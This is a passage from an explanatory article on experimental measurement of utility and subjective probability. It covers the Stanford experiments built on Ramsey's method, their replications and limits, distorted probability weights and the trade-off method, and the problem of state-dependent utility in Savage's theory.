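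The count of twelve depends on some close calls. Three of Subject 10's four ranges included the proportional figure, and the fourth missed it by a cent. Subject 13, by contrast, counts as one of the three exceptions partly because his ranges were wide. His largest loss could have been anywhere between 23¢ and 34¢, which fits either a straight line or a noticeable bend.

The ranges grew wider as the measurement went on. The range for the first sum, at a utility of −3, was 1¢ wide for every student. The average width was 3¢ for the next sum and about 6¢ for the last two. Subject 7's ranges for the sums at utilities of 3 and 5 overlapped. Since wide ranges make the checks easier to pass, his results support the theory less strongly than Subject 1's do.

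### Comparison with the Harvard experiment

No one took part in both the Stanford experiment and Mosteller and Nogee's, so only the general shapes of the curves can be compared. Davidson and colleagues warn against comparing single points with a straight line, because whether a point falls above or below the line depends on which two sums define it. They instead compared how quickly utility changed over neighbouring ranges of money.

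Between a loss of 5¢ and a gain of about 4¢, all but one of Mosteller and Nogee's subjects at Harvard were conservative, meaning that they would accept a lower average payoff to reduce the risk. Over the most similar range at Stanford, nine students were clearly conservative and none took the opposite attitude. For slightly larger gains, thirteen of the Harvard subjects and ten of the Stanford students would accept a lower average payoff for a chance at a bigger prize. Davidson and colleagues found the similarity "fairly striking", given how different the methods were.

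The agreement is encouraging for stakes of a few cents, but it does not extend to Mosteller and Nogee's whole range of prizes, which went up to $5.07. Moscati reports that over this range the Harvard students tended to avoid risk and the National Guardsmen tended to seek it. Since those two groups differed, the nineteen Stanford students may not be typical of people either.

### Coming back for a second session

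Eight of the fifteen students returned a few days to several weeks later, and the experimenters measured their utilities again. Three gave exactly the same results as before, although nobody had reminded them of their earlier choices. Two of the other five came back a third time, and both repeated their second results exactly.

Davidson and colleagues compared each range with the corresponding range from every other session. In 42 of the 48 comparisons the two ranges overlapped, and in 23 they were identical. Eight of the 48 were repeats, because when a student's third results are identical to his second, comparing the third with the first repeats an earlier comparison. Without these repeats, 34 of 40 comparisons overlap and 22 are identical, which is still a high rate of agreement.

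Four of the six comparisons without an overlap came from Subject 4. The range for his largest loss moved from 24–29¢ to 8–14¢, and his other three ranges moved too. He was a foreign student who had some difficulty with English, which Davidson and colleagues thought might have affected his answers. His first results, like those of two other students, fitted a straight line, but his second results did not. The other two comparisons, for Subjects 6 and 12, missed an overlap by 1¢.

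Moscati, describing the 1957 book, writes that ten students repeated the experiment and that nine had similar curves both times. The 1955 report gives eight students, seven of them with substantially consistent results. It also gives a total of ten repeat sessions, so Moscati's figures may count sessions instead of people.

The repeat sessions make it unlikely that the curves reflected passing moods. They are weaker evidence that the curves show how each student valued money in general, because the experimenters used the same kinds of offers in the same setting. A student who followed some private rule for choosing between bets could have repeated his answers just as exactly. But those answers would also have had to pass the checks, so the repeat sessions and the checks are stronger evidence together than either is alone.

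### Belief in one side in four

The experimenters measured how strongly seven students believed that a chosen side of the four-sided die would come up. They had told the students that the die was as fair as a die could be, which makes the objective probability 0.25. The table shows each student's three ranges, which had to overlap for the results to count as consistent.

| | Two gambles | Gamble or sure loss of 4¢ | Gamble or sure gain of 6¢ | Overlap |
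|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 3 | 0.23–0.36 | 0.16–0.32 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.23–0.27 |
| Subject 5 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.10–0.25 | 0.13–0.27 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Subject 6 | 0.17–0.28 | 0.11–0.18 | 0.14–0.25 | 0.17–0.18 |
| Subject 7 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.13–0.26 | 0.00–0.27 | 0.13–0.23 |
| Subject 9 | 0.20–0.24 | 0.21–0.26 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.21–0.24 |
| Subject 12 | 0.41–1.00 | 0.28–0.67 | 0.16–0.35 | none |
| Subject 14 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.25–0.30 | 0.08–0.22 | none |

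The midpoints of the overlaps for the first five students average 0.206. Four of the five overlaps lie entirely below 0.25, and Subject 3's includes 0.25.

A narrow overlap can look more precise than it is. Subject 6's overlap is only 0.01 wide because two much wider ranges barely met. He would have failed the test if the upper limit of his second range had been 0.16 instead of 0.18. Only the choice between two gambles put Subject 5's belief clearly below 0.25, since his other two ranges reached 0.25 and 0.27.

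A taste for gambling could explain Subject 14's failure, since it would raise his second range and lower his third. His choice between two gambles gave a result between those two ranges. This explanation is less convincing for Subject 12, whose choice between two gambles implies that he assigned a probability of at least 0.41 to one particular side of a four-sided die coming up.

In 1948 the psychologists Malcolm Preston and Philip Baratta estimated that events with an objective probability of 0.25 had a subjective probability of 0.195. That is close to the Stanford average, but Preston and Baratta assumed that people value money in proportion to its amount, and most of the Stanford students did not. Mosteller and Nogee, however, seem to have found that the subjective probability of such events was no lower than 0.25. The Stanford results cannot settle the disagreement because they come from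 only five people and the ranges are so wide.

The experimenters measured each student's belief in only one of the die's four sides, so the results do not show whether a student's beliefs in all four added up to 1.

Davidson and colleagues wrote that they included these results mainly to illustrate the method, and that the results "cannot be considered of much importance in themselves". That is a fair description of the 0.206 figure. The illustration still has some value, because earlier measurements of subjective probability had assumed that utility was proportional to money or had not relied wholly on real choices. Davidson and colleagues measured each student's utilities first, as Ramsey had proposed.

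### Small stakes and a favourable setting

The fifteen successes out of nineteen show that some people's choices fit a measurable utility scale under carefully controlled conditions. They are not an estimate of how many people have such a scale, because the students were all men at one university and Davidson and colleagues did not try to sample a wider population.

The sums were also small. The largest on any student's scale was 50¢, or half an hour's pay, and most were much smaller. A student might pay a cent or two for the excitement of a bigger win but not take a similar attitude to a month's wages. We can therefore infer little from the curves about how the students would have chosen a job or an insurance policy. This matters less for testing Ramsey's method, which requires only that the person cares which prize they get and chooses consistently.

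A more serious limitation is that the experimenters did not test the five indifferences that involved a sure sum. Most everyday choices include an option that is at least nearly certain, such as keeping one's money. The fifteen students' choices between gambles fitted the theory, but the experiment did not establish whether the same utilities would predict when they would refuse to gamble at all.

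### What reviewers thought

In a short review of *Decision Making*, a reviewer signing as A. R. A. called the book an important contribution to the study of values and decisions, but considered both subjects "still in their infancy". According to Moscati, the fullest discussion of the experiment was in Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's *Games and Decisions* (1957). Luce and Raiffa thought the experiment "the most elegant in the area", but doubted that anyone could replicate such measurements or apply them outside the laboratory. They still thought the work worth doing, to find out whether the theory held under at least some conditions, however limited.

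In 1958, the economists Daniel Ellsberg and Kenneth Arrow also doubted that the results would extend to other situations, such as choices about larger amounts of money. Even if the scale applied only to small amounts, a student who passed the internal checks had still made choices that fitted it.

At a conference in 1961, Suppes himself called experimental studies of utility measurement "entirely too fragile" to support the large claims people sometimes made for utility theory. He wanted researchers to measure utility where people were making important decisions, and expected operations researchers in government and industry to do so soon. Moscati reports that this did not happen, and that during the 1960s economists lost interest in measuring utility experimentally.

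## Do the measurements survive later experiments and distorted probabilities?

Davidson and colleagues ended their 1955 report by criticizing their own method. Because they had to search for equally spaced sums, they could not fix the prizes in advance, and the students could notice the search. They also had to assume that a student who chose one option over another would do so every time, unless the two were exactly equally good. Delaying the payoffs had made this true in their experiment, but they thought the assumption "unrealistically strong" in general. Mosteller and Nogee's rule, which treats people as indifferent between two options when they choose each half the time, seemed better to them in this respect, but they found it hard to say what would then confirm that the numbers formed an interval scale.

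Over the next four years, members of the group and their collaborators tried several new designs that addressed the faults they had listed, but not the possibility that people give the two sides of an even chance unequal weight.

### Records chosen in advance

Davidson and Suppes avoided the search by fixing the prizes first. In this follow-up, which became chapter III of the 1957 book, students from a Stanford music course chose between gambles for long-playing records. Ten students began and seven finished. In each of three sessions, a student ranked six records and then made 55 choices. One option might give a Bach cantata or an Ives sonata, and the other a von Weber opera or Beethoven's *Diabelli Variations*. A choice drawn at random at the end decided which record the student took home. The gambles came in random order, so the students had no search to notice.

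If a student prefers the gamble on Bach or Ives, the utilities of those two records should add up to at least as much as the utilities of the two records in the other gamble. Six records give 35 pairs of gambles that the student's ranking of the records does not settle, and so 35 inequalities. Usually no set of utilities satisfied them all. Davidson and Suppes therefore allowed for error by adding a fixed amount, the threshold, to the total for whichever gamble the student chose. They used linear programming, a technique for minimizing a quantity subject to inequalities, to find the smallest threshold that made all 35 choices fit. If two totals differed by more than the threshold, the model predicted that the student would choose the gamble with the larger total; otherwise it allowed either choice.

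Davidson and Suppes measured the utilities of ten records in the first two sessions and used them to predict choices between new combinations in the third. Of the 385 choices, 197 fell within the threshold. The model made predictions for the other 188, and 133 (71%) were correct. The students' rankings alone yielded 136 predictions, of which 90 (66%) were correct. Measuring utility allowed more predictions, but they were only slightly more accurate.

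The main problem was that the students changed their minds about the music. Only one of the seven ranked the records consistently in all three sessions. When the threshold was ignored, the model got 48 of her choices right and 6 wrong. Another student had heard some Handel sonatas the night before her first session and ranked a Handel record first. A third decided halfway through a session that she now liked Bartók better than Bach. Davidson and Suppes had expected serious music students to have stable tastes, and concluded that an experimenter should check that tastes are stable before measuring utility.

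### Eight sailors and a taste for gambling

When the prizes were money, the threshold meant that the model could allow a person to choose a gamble that was worse whichever way the die fell. Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Non-Linear Model for the Experimental Measurement of Utility*, give an example in which winning 50¢ has a utility of 49, winning 45¢ a utility of 46, losing 45¢ a utility of −47 and losing 50¢ a utility of −51. A gamble that wins 50¢ or loses 45¢ has a total of 2, and one that wins 45¢ or loses 50¢ has a total of −5. These totals differ by 7, so if the threshold is 8, the model allows a person to choose the second gamble.

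Suppes and Walsh replaced the added threshold with a multiplier. Their model compares the utility a person gains by choosing one option if the die falls one way with the utility they give up if it falls the other way. It makes a definite prediction only when one of these amounts is more than a certain multiple of the other. If an option is better however the die falls, the person gives up nothing by choosing it, so no multiplier can make the worse option acceptable.

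They tested the model on eight sailors from the Moffett Field air base, using sums between a loss of 39¢ and a gain of 42¢ to estimate each man's utilities. They then predicted 70 further choices by each sailor. With the multiplier, the model predicted 128 choices correctly and 53 incorrectly, and made no definite prediction for 379. When they ignored the multiplier and predicted that each sailor would choose the option with the higher expected utility, 306 predictions were right and 222 wrong. Predictions based on expected money value were right 257 times and wrong 191 times.

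The utility model did only slightly better than expected money value, though Suppes and Walsh judged it clearly better. Its success rate was 58%, compared with 57%, and its advantage was mostly that it produced fewer ties. Much of its advantage also came from one sailor, for whom it got 61 choices right and 8 wrong. For the other seven, it was right 245 times and wrong 214 times, while expected money value was right 226 times and wrong 166 times. The model's account of uncertain choices also failed. Predictions should have become more reliable as one gap grew relative to the other, but only that sailor's results came close to showing this.

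Royden and colleagues studied the same sailors, along with eight Stanford students, to find out whether a taste for gambling explained their choices. They assumed that a person values a gamble at its average payoff in money plus an extra amount, positive or negative, for the gamble itself. They measured this extra amount, the utility of gambling, by finding the sure sum that was as good as the gamble and subtracting the average payoff. For example, a gamble on winning 20¢ or losing 10¢ has an average payoff of 5¢, so someone who would exchange it for a sure 7¢ has a utility of gambling of 2¢. They did this for 27 gambles per person, and assumed that the utility of gambling depended only on the average payoff and the difference between the two possible payoffs.

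Royden and colleagues left out three students who always chose the higher average payoff. For the other thirteen people, they looked at cases where the gambling model and expected money value predicted different choices. The gambling model did better 210 times and worse 166 times for the sailors, but better 95 times and worse 114 times for the students. They thought that a definite utility of gambling might be more developed in some cultural groups than in others. The samples are too small to say much about sailors or students in general, but the results count against correcting everyone's choices by the same amount.

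Only two people, both students, liked every kind of gamble, and nobody disliked every kind. One sailor was indifferent between losing 2¢ for certain and a gamble that would win him 4¢ or lose him $5. A curved utility scale predicted the sailors' choices better than the gambling model did, which suggests that their apparent taste for gambling came partly from how they valued the sums.

### Choices that vary by chance

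In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and the economist Jacob Marschak examined the assumption that choices are perfectly stable. They tested a theory in which a person chooses one option over another with some probability, and the probability is higher when the gap in utility is larger. In this theory, two options are equally good if the person chooses each half the time.

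Offering the same choice repeatedly may not be a good way to estimate these probabilities. In a pilot study, people almost always repeated their first answer, and their remarks suggested that they remembered it. Memory may also explain some of the students' consistency within a session in the earlier Stanford experiment. That consistency had justified looking for a single switching point, so the pilot study casts some doubt on the earlier experiment too.

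Davidson and Marschak therefore never offered the same pair twice. Seventeen students from a logic class made 319 choices each, and the experimenters looked for cycles, such as choosing gamble A over B, B over C, and C over A. They also looked for cycles in how students ranked gaps in utility, which they compared using even-chance gambles, as Ramsey had. Random choices would produce a cycle in 25% of such sets of three. The students produced cycles in 10.4% of the sets for gambles and 10.7% of the sets for utility gaps. The overall rate fell from 13.4% to 7.4% over the three sessions.

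Students might avoid cycles only because they follow a simple rule, such as always taking the higher average payoff. To test this, Davidson and Marschak looked at sets of three choices in which the first two left a cycle possible. Predicting that the third choice would avoid the cycle was right 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.2% for predicting the higher average payoff and 69.0% for predicting from the student's general liking for wide or narrow spreads.

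These results support the idea that people's choices follow a utility scale with some random variation. They are weaker evidence for expected utility, because many other theories also assign each gamble a single value and so rule out cycles among gambles except by chance. One of these theories creates a problem for the first step of Ramsey's method.

### Equal weight is not the same as half

In rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in the early 1980s, the weight that a prize receives depends on whether it is the better or the worse of the two. The value of a two-prize gamble is:

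*w* × utility of the better prize + (1 − *w*) × utility of the worse prize

Here *w* is the weight a person gives to the event that brings the better prize. It need not equal the event's probability, or even the person's degree of belief in it. Someone may be quite sure that a die is fair and still, in an even-chance gamble on it, give the event that brings the better prize a weight of 0.42, perhaps because they think more about the worse prize.

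Suppose this person values money in proportion to its amount. The experimenter offers a gamble that wins 13¢ on ZOJ and loses 7¢ on ZEJ, and another with the outcomes swapped. Both are worth 0.42 × 13 − 0.58 × 7 = 1.4¢, so the person is indifferent and passes Ramsey's test. The test shows that ZOJ and ZEJ have equal weight when each brings the better outcome. Ramsey concluded that the weight was ½ because he assumed that the two weights add up to 1, but here they add up to 0.84.

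The error enters the Stanford scale with the first question, which asks for the sum that makes a gamble on 6¢ or *x* as good as a sure loss of 4¢. The two fixed sums have utilities of 1 and −1, so the utility *u* of *x* satisfies:

−1 = 0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × *u*

This gives *u* = −1.42 ÷ 0.58, or about −2.45, but the experimenter records it as −3. The table shows the results for all six sums.

| Utility the experimenter records | True utility at weight 0.42 | Sum found | Sum found at weight ½ |
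|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3.90 | −18.5¢ | −24¢ |
| −3 | −2.45 | −11.2¢ | −14¢ |
| −1 | −1 | −4¢ | −4¢ |
| 1 | 1 | 6¢ | 6¢ |
| 3 | 3 | 16¢ | 16¢ |
| 5 | 5 | 26¢ | 26¢ |

The upper four sums are correct. In each of the first two questions, the worse prize is −4¢ in one option and −11.2¢ in the other. The better prize has to make up for this difference, so the step from −4¢ to 6¢ in the first question must equal the step from 6¢ to 16¢ in the second in utility. The weight is the same in both questions, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The steps below −4¢ are equal to one another for a similar reason, but each is worth 1.45 instead of 2.

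### Why the checks could miss it

Davidson and colleagues ran four checks. The first three balance a step above −4¢ in the better prize against a step below −4¢ in the worse prize. The questions used to build the scale had already balanced such steps, so these three checks succeed at any weight. The correction for a taste for gambling would not have helped either, because the experimenters made it only when the first check failed.

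Only the last check can reveal the problem. It compares 26¢ or −4¢ with 16¢ or *x*, so the step from −4¢ to 6¢ now appears in the worse prize. The first option is worth 0.42 × 26 − 0.58 × 4 = 8.6¢ to this person, and the second is worth the same when *x* is about 3.2¢, whereas the scale predicts 6¢.

A difference of almost 3¢ would have been easy to see if the experimenters had known the sums exactly. Working in whole cents, however, they would have found these ranges for the same person:

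- −21¢ to −17¢ for the lowest sum
- −12¢ to −11¢ for the next
- 15¢ to 18¢ for the sum at a utility of 3
- 23¢ to 30¢ for the highest

The last check combines the uncertainty in the last two of these sums and gives a range from −1¢ to 7¢. This includes 6¢, so the person passes. The ranges in this example are about as wide as the real students' ranges were on average, so the experiment could not reliably have detected a weight of 0.42. It could have detected a more extreme weight, such as 0.35, where the range would run from −2¢ to 5¢ and the person would fail.

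Davidson and colleagues reported ranges for the four sums they measured for each student but not for the checks, so their tables do not show how close anyone came to failing. Some of the comparisons they left out would have been more sensitive. For instance, the scale predicts that a gamble on 16¢ or −4¢ is as good as a sure 6¢, but this person would accept 4.4¢ instead of the gamble. A dislike of gambling could also have produced that answer.

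Uneven weights would also change how we read the students' utility curves. Subjects 2, 9 and 12 had a first range of −12¢ to −11¢, as in the example. Six other students reached the same point on the scale at a smaller loss. Davidson and colleagues described these nine as conservative about small losses, but some of them may have given the better prize less than half the weight. Uneven weights can't explain why ten students needed less than the proportional 16¢ to reach a utility of 3, because the method measures that amount correctly at any weight. The evidence that students would take risks for small wins is therefore more secure than the evidence that they were cautious about small losses.

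Distorted probabilities can also bias the measurement of belief. Suppose the same person believes to degree ¼ that one side of the four-sided die will come up, but gives the better prize a weight of 0.29 when it depends on that side and 0.57 when it depends on the other three. The three comparisons used at Stanford would then give degrees of belief of about 0.35, 0.34 and 0.37. With ranges as wide as the students' were, these results would probably overlap and seem to confirm one another, although all three are too high. Agreement between the three measurements therefore does not guarantee that they are right. The five students with consistent results averaged 0.206, so they show no sign of this pattern.

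### Equal steps at any weight

Wakker and Deneffe (1996), in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities are Distorted or Unknown*, found a way to measure utility without knowing the probability weight. Their trade-off method relies on the same fact that made the upper half of the Stanford scale accurate. It holds the difference between the worse prizes fixed and finds a series of improvements in the better prize that each compensate for that difference.

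Take B from the rain example, who values money by its square root, and suppose that B gives the better prize a weight of 0.4. The investigator chooses an event and asks for the sum *x* that makes these gambles equally good:

- *x* if the event happens, £4 if it does not
- £36 if the event happens, £16 if it does not

By choosing the first gamble, B gives up the difference between £16 and £4 if the event does not happen. That difference is worth 4 − 2 = 2 to B and has a weight of 0.6. The improvement from £36 to *x* has a weight of 0.4, so it must be worth 0.6 × 2 ÷ 0.4 = 3. Since √36 is 6, √*x* must be 9, and B answers £81. The investigator then replaces £36 with £81 and asks again, and B answers £144. Repeating the step with £144 gives £225.

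The square roots of £36, £81, £144 and £225 are 6, 9, 12 and 15, so the steps are equal. If B had given both sides a weight of ½, the answers would have been £64, £100 and £144, with square roots of 8, 10 and 12. The steps would have been smaller but still equal. In general, if *R* and *r* are the two fixed prizes, every answer satisfies:

*w* × (utility of new sum − utility of old sum) = (1 − *w*) × (utility of *R* − utility of *r*)

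Because the right-hand side never changes, every step on the left must have the same utility as long as *w* is constant and above zero. The investigator does not need to know *w*.

The method therefore doesn't require an even-chance event. Wakker and Deneffe say the investigator could use the success of an operation, or even tell people that one outcome will "probably" occur, provided people interpret the word the same way each time. The varying sum must also remain the better prize, since a change in rank could change its weight. Under these conditions the method works for expected utility, rank-dependent utility and prospect theory, the account of choice under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

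Wakker and Deneffe's method still has some of the Stanford design's faults. Each question depends on the previous answer, so the investigator cannot fix the outcomes in advance, and an early mistake affects all the later sums. Wakker and Deneffe also acknowledge that their method usually needs a few more questions than the older methods, and more complicated gambles.

### Years of life and foreign elections

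Wakker and Deneffe tried the method on students and medical residents, who imagined having one of two diseases and choosing between two operations. The outcomes were numbers of years of healthy life, starting from six. The experimenters deliberately gave only vague information about the probability of each disease. They kept the answers of 41 of the 54 participants and excluded the other 13, who had misunderstood the questions, left some unanswered, or found no number of years large enough to make them indifferent in the last question.

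The same people then answered questions much like Ramsey's halvings. Each person gave the number of years of certain survival they considered as good as a stated even chance of surviving either six years or the longest time found by the trade-off method. Two more questions, one for each half, divided the halves in the same way. If people maximize expected utility, the two methods should give the same results.

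| | A quarter of the way up | Halfway | Three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life, trade-off method | 11.3 | 17.0 | 23.1 |
| Years of life, repeated halving | 10.1 | 15.2 | 21.4 |
| Money, trade-off method | 0.238 | 0.475 | 0.730 |
| Money, repeated halving | 0.216 | 0.462 | 0.697 |

The money figures come from a second experiment, in which 36 researchers and students imagined investing in a foreign country before an election. Each figure is the value placed on a sum, on a scale from 0 for the lowest amount to 1 for the highest. Someone who valued money in proportion to its amount would have 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for the three sums in between.

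For years of life, halving gave significantly lower numbers than the trade-off method at all three points. The halfway figure of 15.2 years lies about 0.42 of the way up the average trade-off scale. If uneven weights caused the whole difference, people gave the better outcome of a 50-50 gamble a weight of roughly 0.42. For money, the same calculation gives about 0.49, and the two methods did not differ significantly.

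This is somewhat reassuring about the Stanford experiment, which also used money, but an average can hide differences between people. In the later money experiment, halving gave lower results at all three points for ten people and higher results at all three for nine. Some may have given the better prize too little weight and others too much. Davidson and colleagues measured each student separately, so they could not rely on such errors cancelling out.

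The comparison has other weaknesses. The outcomes were imaginary, so nobody lost anything by answering carelessly. The trade-off questions always came first, because the other questions used their results, and people may have answered differently after practice. Wakker and Deneffe also list the form of the question, alongside distorted probabilities, as a possible cause of such discrepancies. Results from their third method support this caution. In that method, people stated what probability of the longest survival would be as good as a given number of years for certain. For the point a quarter of the way up the trade-off scale, the average answer was 0.535 for years of life and 0.358 for money, whereas expected utility predicts 0.25 for both.

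### Measuring the weights too

Later researchers used the trade-off method to measure probability weights as well as utilities. Blavatskyy, who designed a more efficient procedure, credits Mohammed Abdellaoui and, separately, Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto with the first robust methods of this kind, both published in 2000. Köbberling and Wakker based a set of conditions for expected utility on the measurement of utility, as an alternative to Savage's conditions for cases where the probabilities are unknown. Many economists still measure attitudes to risk with lists of choices that do not separate the curvature of a person's utility from how they weight probabilities.

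Once an investigator has equal steps in utility, finding a weight takes only one more question. B's sums of £36, £81 and £144 have positions of 0, 0.5 and 1 on a scale. The investigator asks B what sure sum is as good as a bet that pays £144 if a coin lands heads and £36 if it lands tails. If B gives heads a weight of 0.4, the answer is £70.56, because its square root is 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 6 = 8.4. That is 0.4 of the way from 6 to 12, so the answer's position on the scale equals the weight.

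Ramsey used this same calculation to measure belief. For a coin, B can say that heads and tails are equally likely, so a result of 0.4 suggests uneven weighting. If the event were rain, the same result could come from someone who believed in rain to degree 0.4 and weighted it accordingly, or from someone who believed in it to degree ½ but gave the better prize less weight. The trade-off method corrects the utilities, but Ramsey's last step gives a degree of belief only if the person's weights match their beliefs.

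## Could different beliefs and desires fit the same choices?

Someone may weight every event correctly, maximize expected utility, and still mislead an investigator who uses Ramsey's method, because the swapping test identifies an even chance only if the event does not change how much the prizes matter. People can care about the event in other ways without affecting the result.

### Hope and need

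Suppose that someone hopes a coin will land heads, and that heads adds *h* to the utility of whatever else they get. If they believe in heads to degree *b*, the two gambles in Ramsey's test have these expected utilities:

- α if heads, β if tails: *b*(α + *h*) + (1 − *b*)β
- β if heads, α if tails: *b*(β + *h*) + (1 − *b*)α

The expected utilities of both gambles include *bh*, because the coin is as likely to land heads whichever gamble the person takes. Subtracting one from the other cancels *bh* and leaves (2*b* − 1)(α − β), as in Ramsey's original algebra. The person is therefore indifferent only if *b* is ½, even if they hope for heads.

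Now suppose that a strike would stop a worker's wages, so that any prize would be worth twice as much to the worker if the strike went ahead. The worker believes to degree ⅓ that it will. If α and β are the values of the prizes without a strike, the gambles are worth:

- α if there is a strike, β if not: ⅓ × 2α + ⅔ × β = ⅔(α + β)
- β if there is a strike, α if not: ⅓ × 2β + ⅔ × α = ⅔(α + β)

The worker is indifferent whatever the prizes are. The investigator will conclude that the worker believes to degree ½ that the strike will happen, and repeating the test with other sums will seem to confirm it. The worker probably also dislikes the strike, but this dislike cancels out as the hope for heads did.

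In general, if an event multiplies the value of every prize by *k*, the investigator will measure an actual belief of *b* as *bk* ÷ (*bk* + 1 − *b*). In the rain example, A valued a bet paying £36 if it rained the same as £9 for certain, and a bet paying £36 if it stayed dry the same as £27 for certain, so the investigator inferred a belief in rain of ¼. The same answers fit someone who believes in rain to degree 1/7 and values money twice as much on wet days. For that person, £9 for certain is worth (1/7 × 2 + 6/7) × 9, or 72/7, and the bet on rain is worth 1/7 × 2 × 36, which is also 72/7. A's answers also fit someone who believes in rain to degree 0.4 and values money half as much on wet days.

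The coin tosses that distinguished A from B don't distinguish these three people. All three value money in proportion to its amount on any given day, so they would all find £18 as good as a toss-up between £36 and nothing.

Unlike in the puppy example, the error here affects only the belief in the strike. An investigator who mistook the strike for an even chance would still build a correct scale, because both sides of each gamble have the same weight of ⅔. The scale would then give the right belief in any unrelated event that did not change the value of money.

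### A comparison that no bet offers

Ramsey's definition of ethical neutrality rules out the strike because it compares worlds that differ in a single fact, and £36 with a strike differs in value from £36 without one. The definition also rules out the coin that someone hopes will land heads, so it is stricter than the test requires.

The investigator still has to find out whether an event is ethically neutral. The worker cannot choose whether a strike happens, so no choice between bets compares £36 with a strike and £36 without one. Ramsey's imaginary investigator could offer those two worlds directly, but a real one can only ask the worker how much more the money would matter during a strike.

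In *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, Baccelli (2019) reads Davidson and Suppes as identifying neutral events by the swapping test alone. The test cannot do this, because an event could pass it with every pair of prizes while an agent with suitable utilities believed the event to any degree between 0 and 1. Baccelli therefore denies that Ramsey's approach solves the problem, "unless one equates solving a problem with assuming that it is solved". Baccelli is right about the test, but whether the ​objection also holds against Ramsey depends on how much evidence besides bets Ramsey may use.

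Decision theorists call utility state-dependent if the value of an outcome varies with the state, meaning how the world turns out. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane explained the difficulty in 1990 with an example about exchange rates, which Baccelli adapts. Suppose that a pound will be worth one dollar if some event happens and two dollars if it does not. Someone is indifferent between getting $30 if the event happens and getting $15 for certain, which suggests that they give the event a probability of ½. The same person is indifferent between getting £30 if the event happens and getting £10 for certain, which suggests a probability of ⅓.

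The answers are consistent with each other. If a dollar is always worth the same to this person, and they give the event a probability of ½, the £30 bet is worth an average of $15. So is £10 for certain, because it will be worth either $10 or $20. But if a pound is always worth the same to them, a probability of ⅓ explains all their choices equally well. The investigator can get either number by choosing which currency to treat as constant in value.

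### Starting with belief

Savage's theory reverses Ramsey's order and measures belief before utility. An "act" assigns an outcome to every state, as a bet does. To find out which of two events someone thinks more likely, the investigator asks which one they would rather have a prize depend on. Enough of these comparisons, including some with events divided into many equally likely parts, give each event a numerical probability. The investigator then uses the probabilities to measure utility.

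This order needs no ethically neutral event, but does need strong assumptions about outcomes. One of Savage's postulates requires that a person who prefers one outcome to another keep that preference whichever event occurs, except for events that make no difference to any of their choices. Another requires that the event they would rather bet on stay the same when the prizes change.

Bradley thinks Savage's theory defends expected utility much more successfully than Ramsey's does. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, if two actions have the same outcome when some condition holds, a person should choose between them by their outcomes when it does not hold. Unlike Ramsey's axiom about equal differences, this principle can seem reasonable to someone who does not already believe in expected utility.

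Savage's theorem gives a single set of probabilities only if we also assume that each outcome has the same utility in every state. Without that assumption, an investigator could double the probability of one state relative to the others and halve the utilities in that state, and the same choices would follow. Savage's postulates do not rule this out. As *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) explains, choices can test whether a description whose utilities do not vary by state fits a person, but they cannot show that the description is true.

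### Mr Smith's wife

The economist Robert Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter that Jacques Drèze later published as *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). It led to a well-known example in which Mr Smith's wife is gravely ill and needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. An investigator wants to infer from Mr Smith's bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. But he loves her, and money may not mean the same to him if she dies.

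*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes four ways he might react. In each, a prize of *x* dollars is worth *x* to him if the operation succeeds.

| If the operation fails, Mr Smith | Value of $*x* after failure | His belief in failure | What Savage's method finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| becomes more cautious | √*x* | ½ | no consistent order of likelihood |
| gives up worldly goods | −*x* | ⅓ | failure seems less likely than an impossible event |
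| no longer cares about anything | the same for all *x* | ½ | a belief in failure of 0 |
| enjoys everything half as much | *x*/2 | ½ | a belief in failure of ⅓ |

We can detect the problem from the cautious husband's choices, because they break Savage's postulate about changing the prizes. He believes to degree 1/10 in an event that can happen only if the operation succeeds. With a prize of $100, he would rather bet on this event than on the operation failing, because 1/10 × 100 is more than ½ × √100. With a prize of $9, he would rather bet on failure, because ½ × √9 is more than 1/10 × 9. The husband who gives up worldly goods breaks the other postulate, since he would prefer less money to more if his wife died.

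The last two husbands satisfy every postulate. The one who would enjoy everything half as much if his wife died values $50 if she lives as much as $100 if she dies. A man who values money the same in both cases but thinks she is twice as likely to live as to die would make the same choices. The difference could matter a great deal to the wife if, as Baccelli supposes, her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure and she wants his opinion before agreeing to it. She would infer from his bets that he gives her a ⅔ chance of survival, when he actually believes it is ½.

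Savage answered such cases by describing the outcomes more fully. Mr Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", which can have different values. But Savage's theory requires people to rank acts that assign any outcome to any state, including an act that gives "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. Schipper (2016), in *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty*, quotes Aumann's example of such a nonsensical act: "You get sunshine if it rains, and rain otherwise."

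Schipper shows how common these impossible acts are. Suppose a person chooses whether to own a firm, and either choice may bring $100 or nothing. There are then four states, one for each combination of what the two choices would bring. Sixteen acts assign $100 or nothing to each state, but only four are possible. The other twelve give $100 in the state where neither choice would bring it, or nothing in the state where both would bring $100. One of these twelve gives $100 in every state, yet Savage needs such constant acts to define which outcomes the person prefers.

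Schipper points out that keeping only the acts that make sense leaves fewer choices from which to infer beliefs. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2020), in *States and Contingencies*, also warn that specifying states in enough detail to remove all uncertainty can make preferences impossible to observe. They propose using "contingencies", which can leave some uncertainty but still let an investigator observe preferences.

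### Did Ramsey assume less?

Bradley thinks Ramsey avoided this trouble. Hot chocolate is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot day, so a theory should not require it to have the same value in all weather. Ramsey needed only a few ethically neutral propositions. His outcomes could include the weather, and he did not have to offer "hot chocolate on a cold evening" as the prize if the evening turned out hot.

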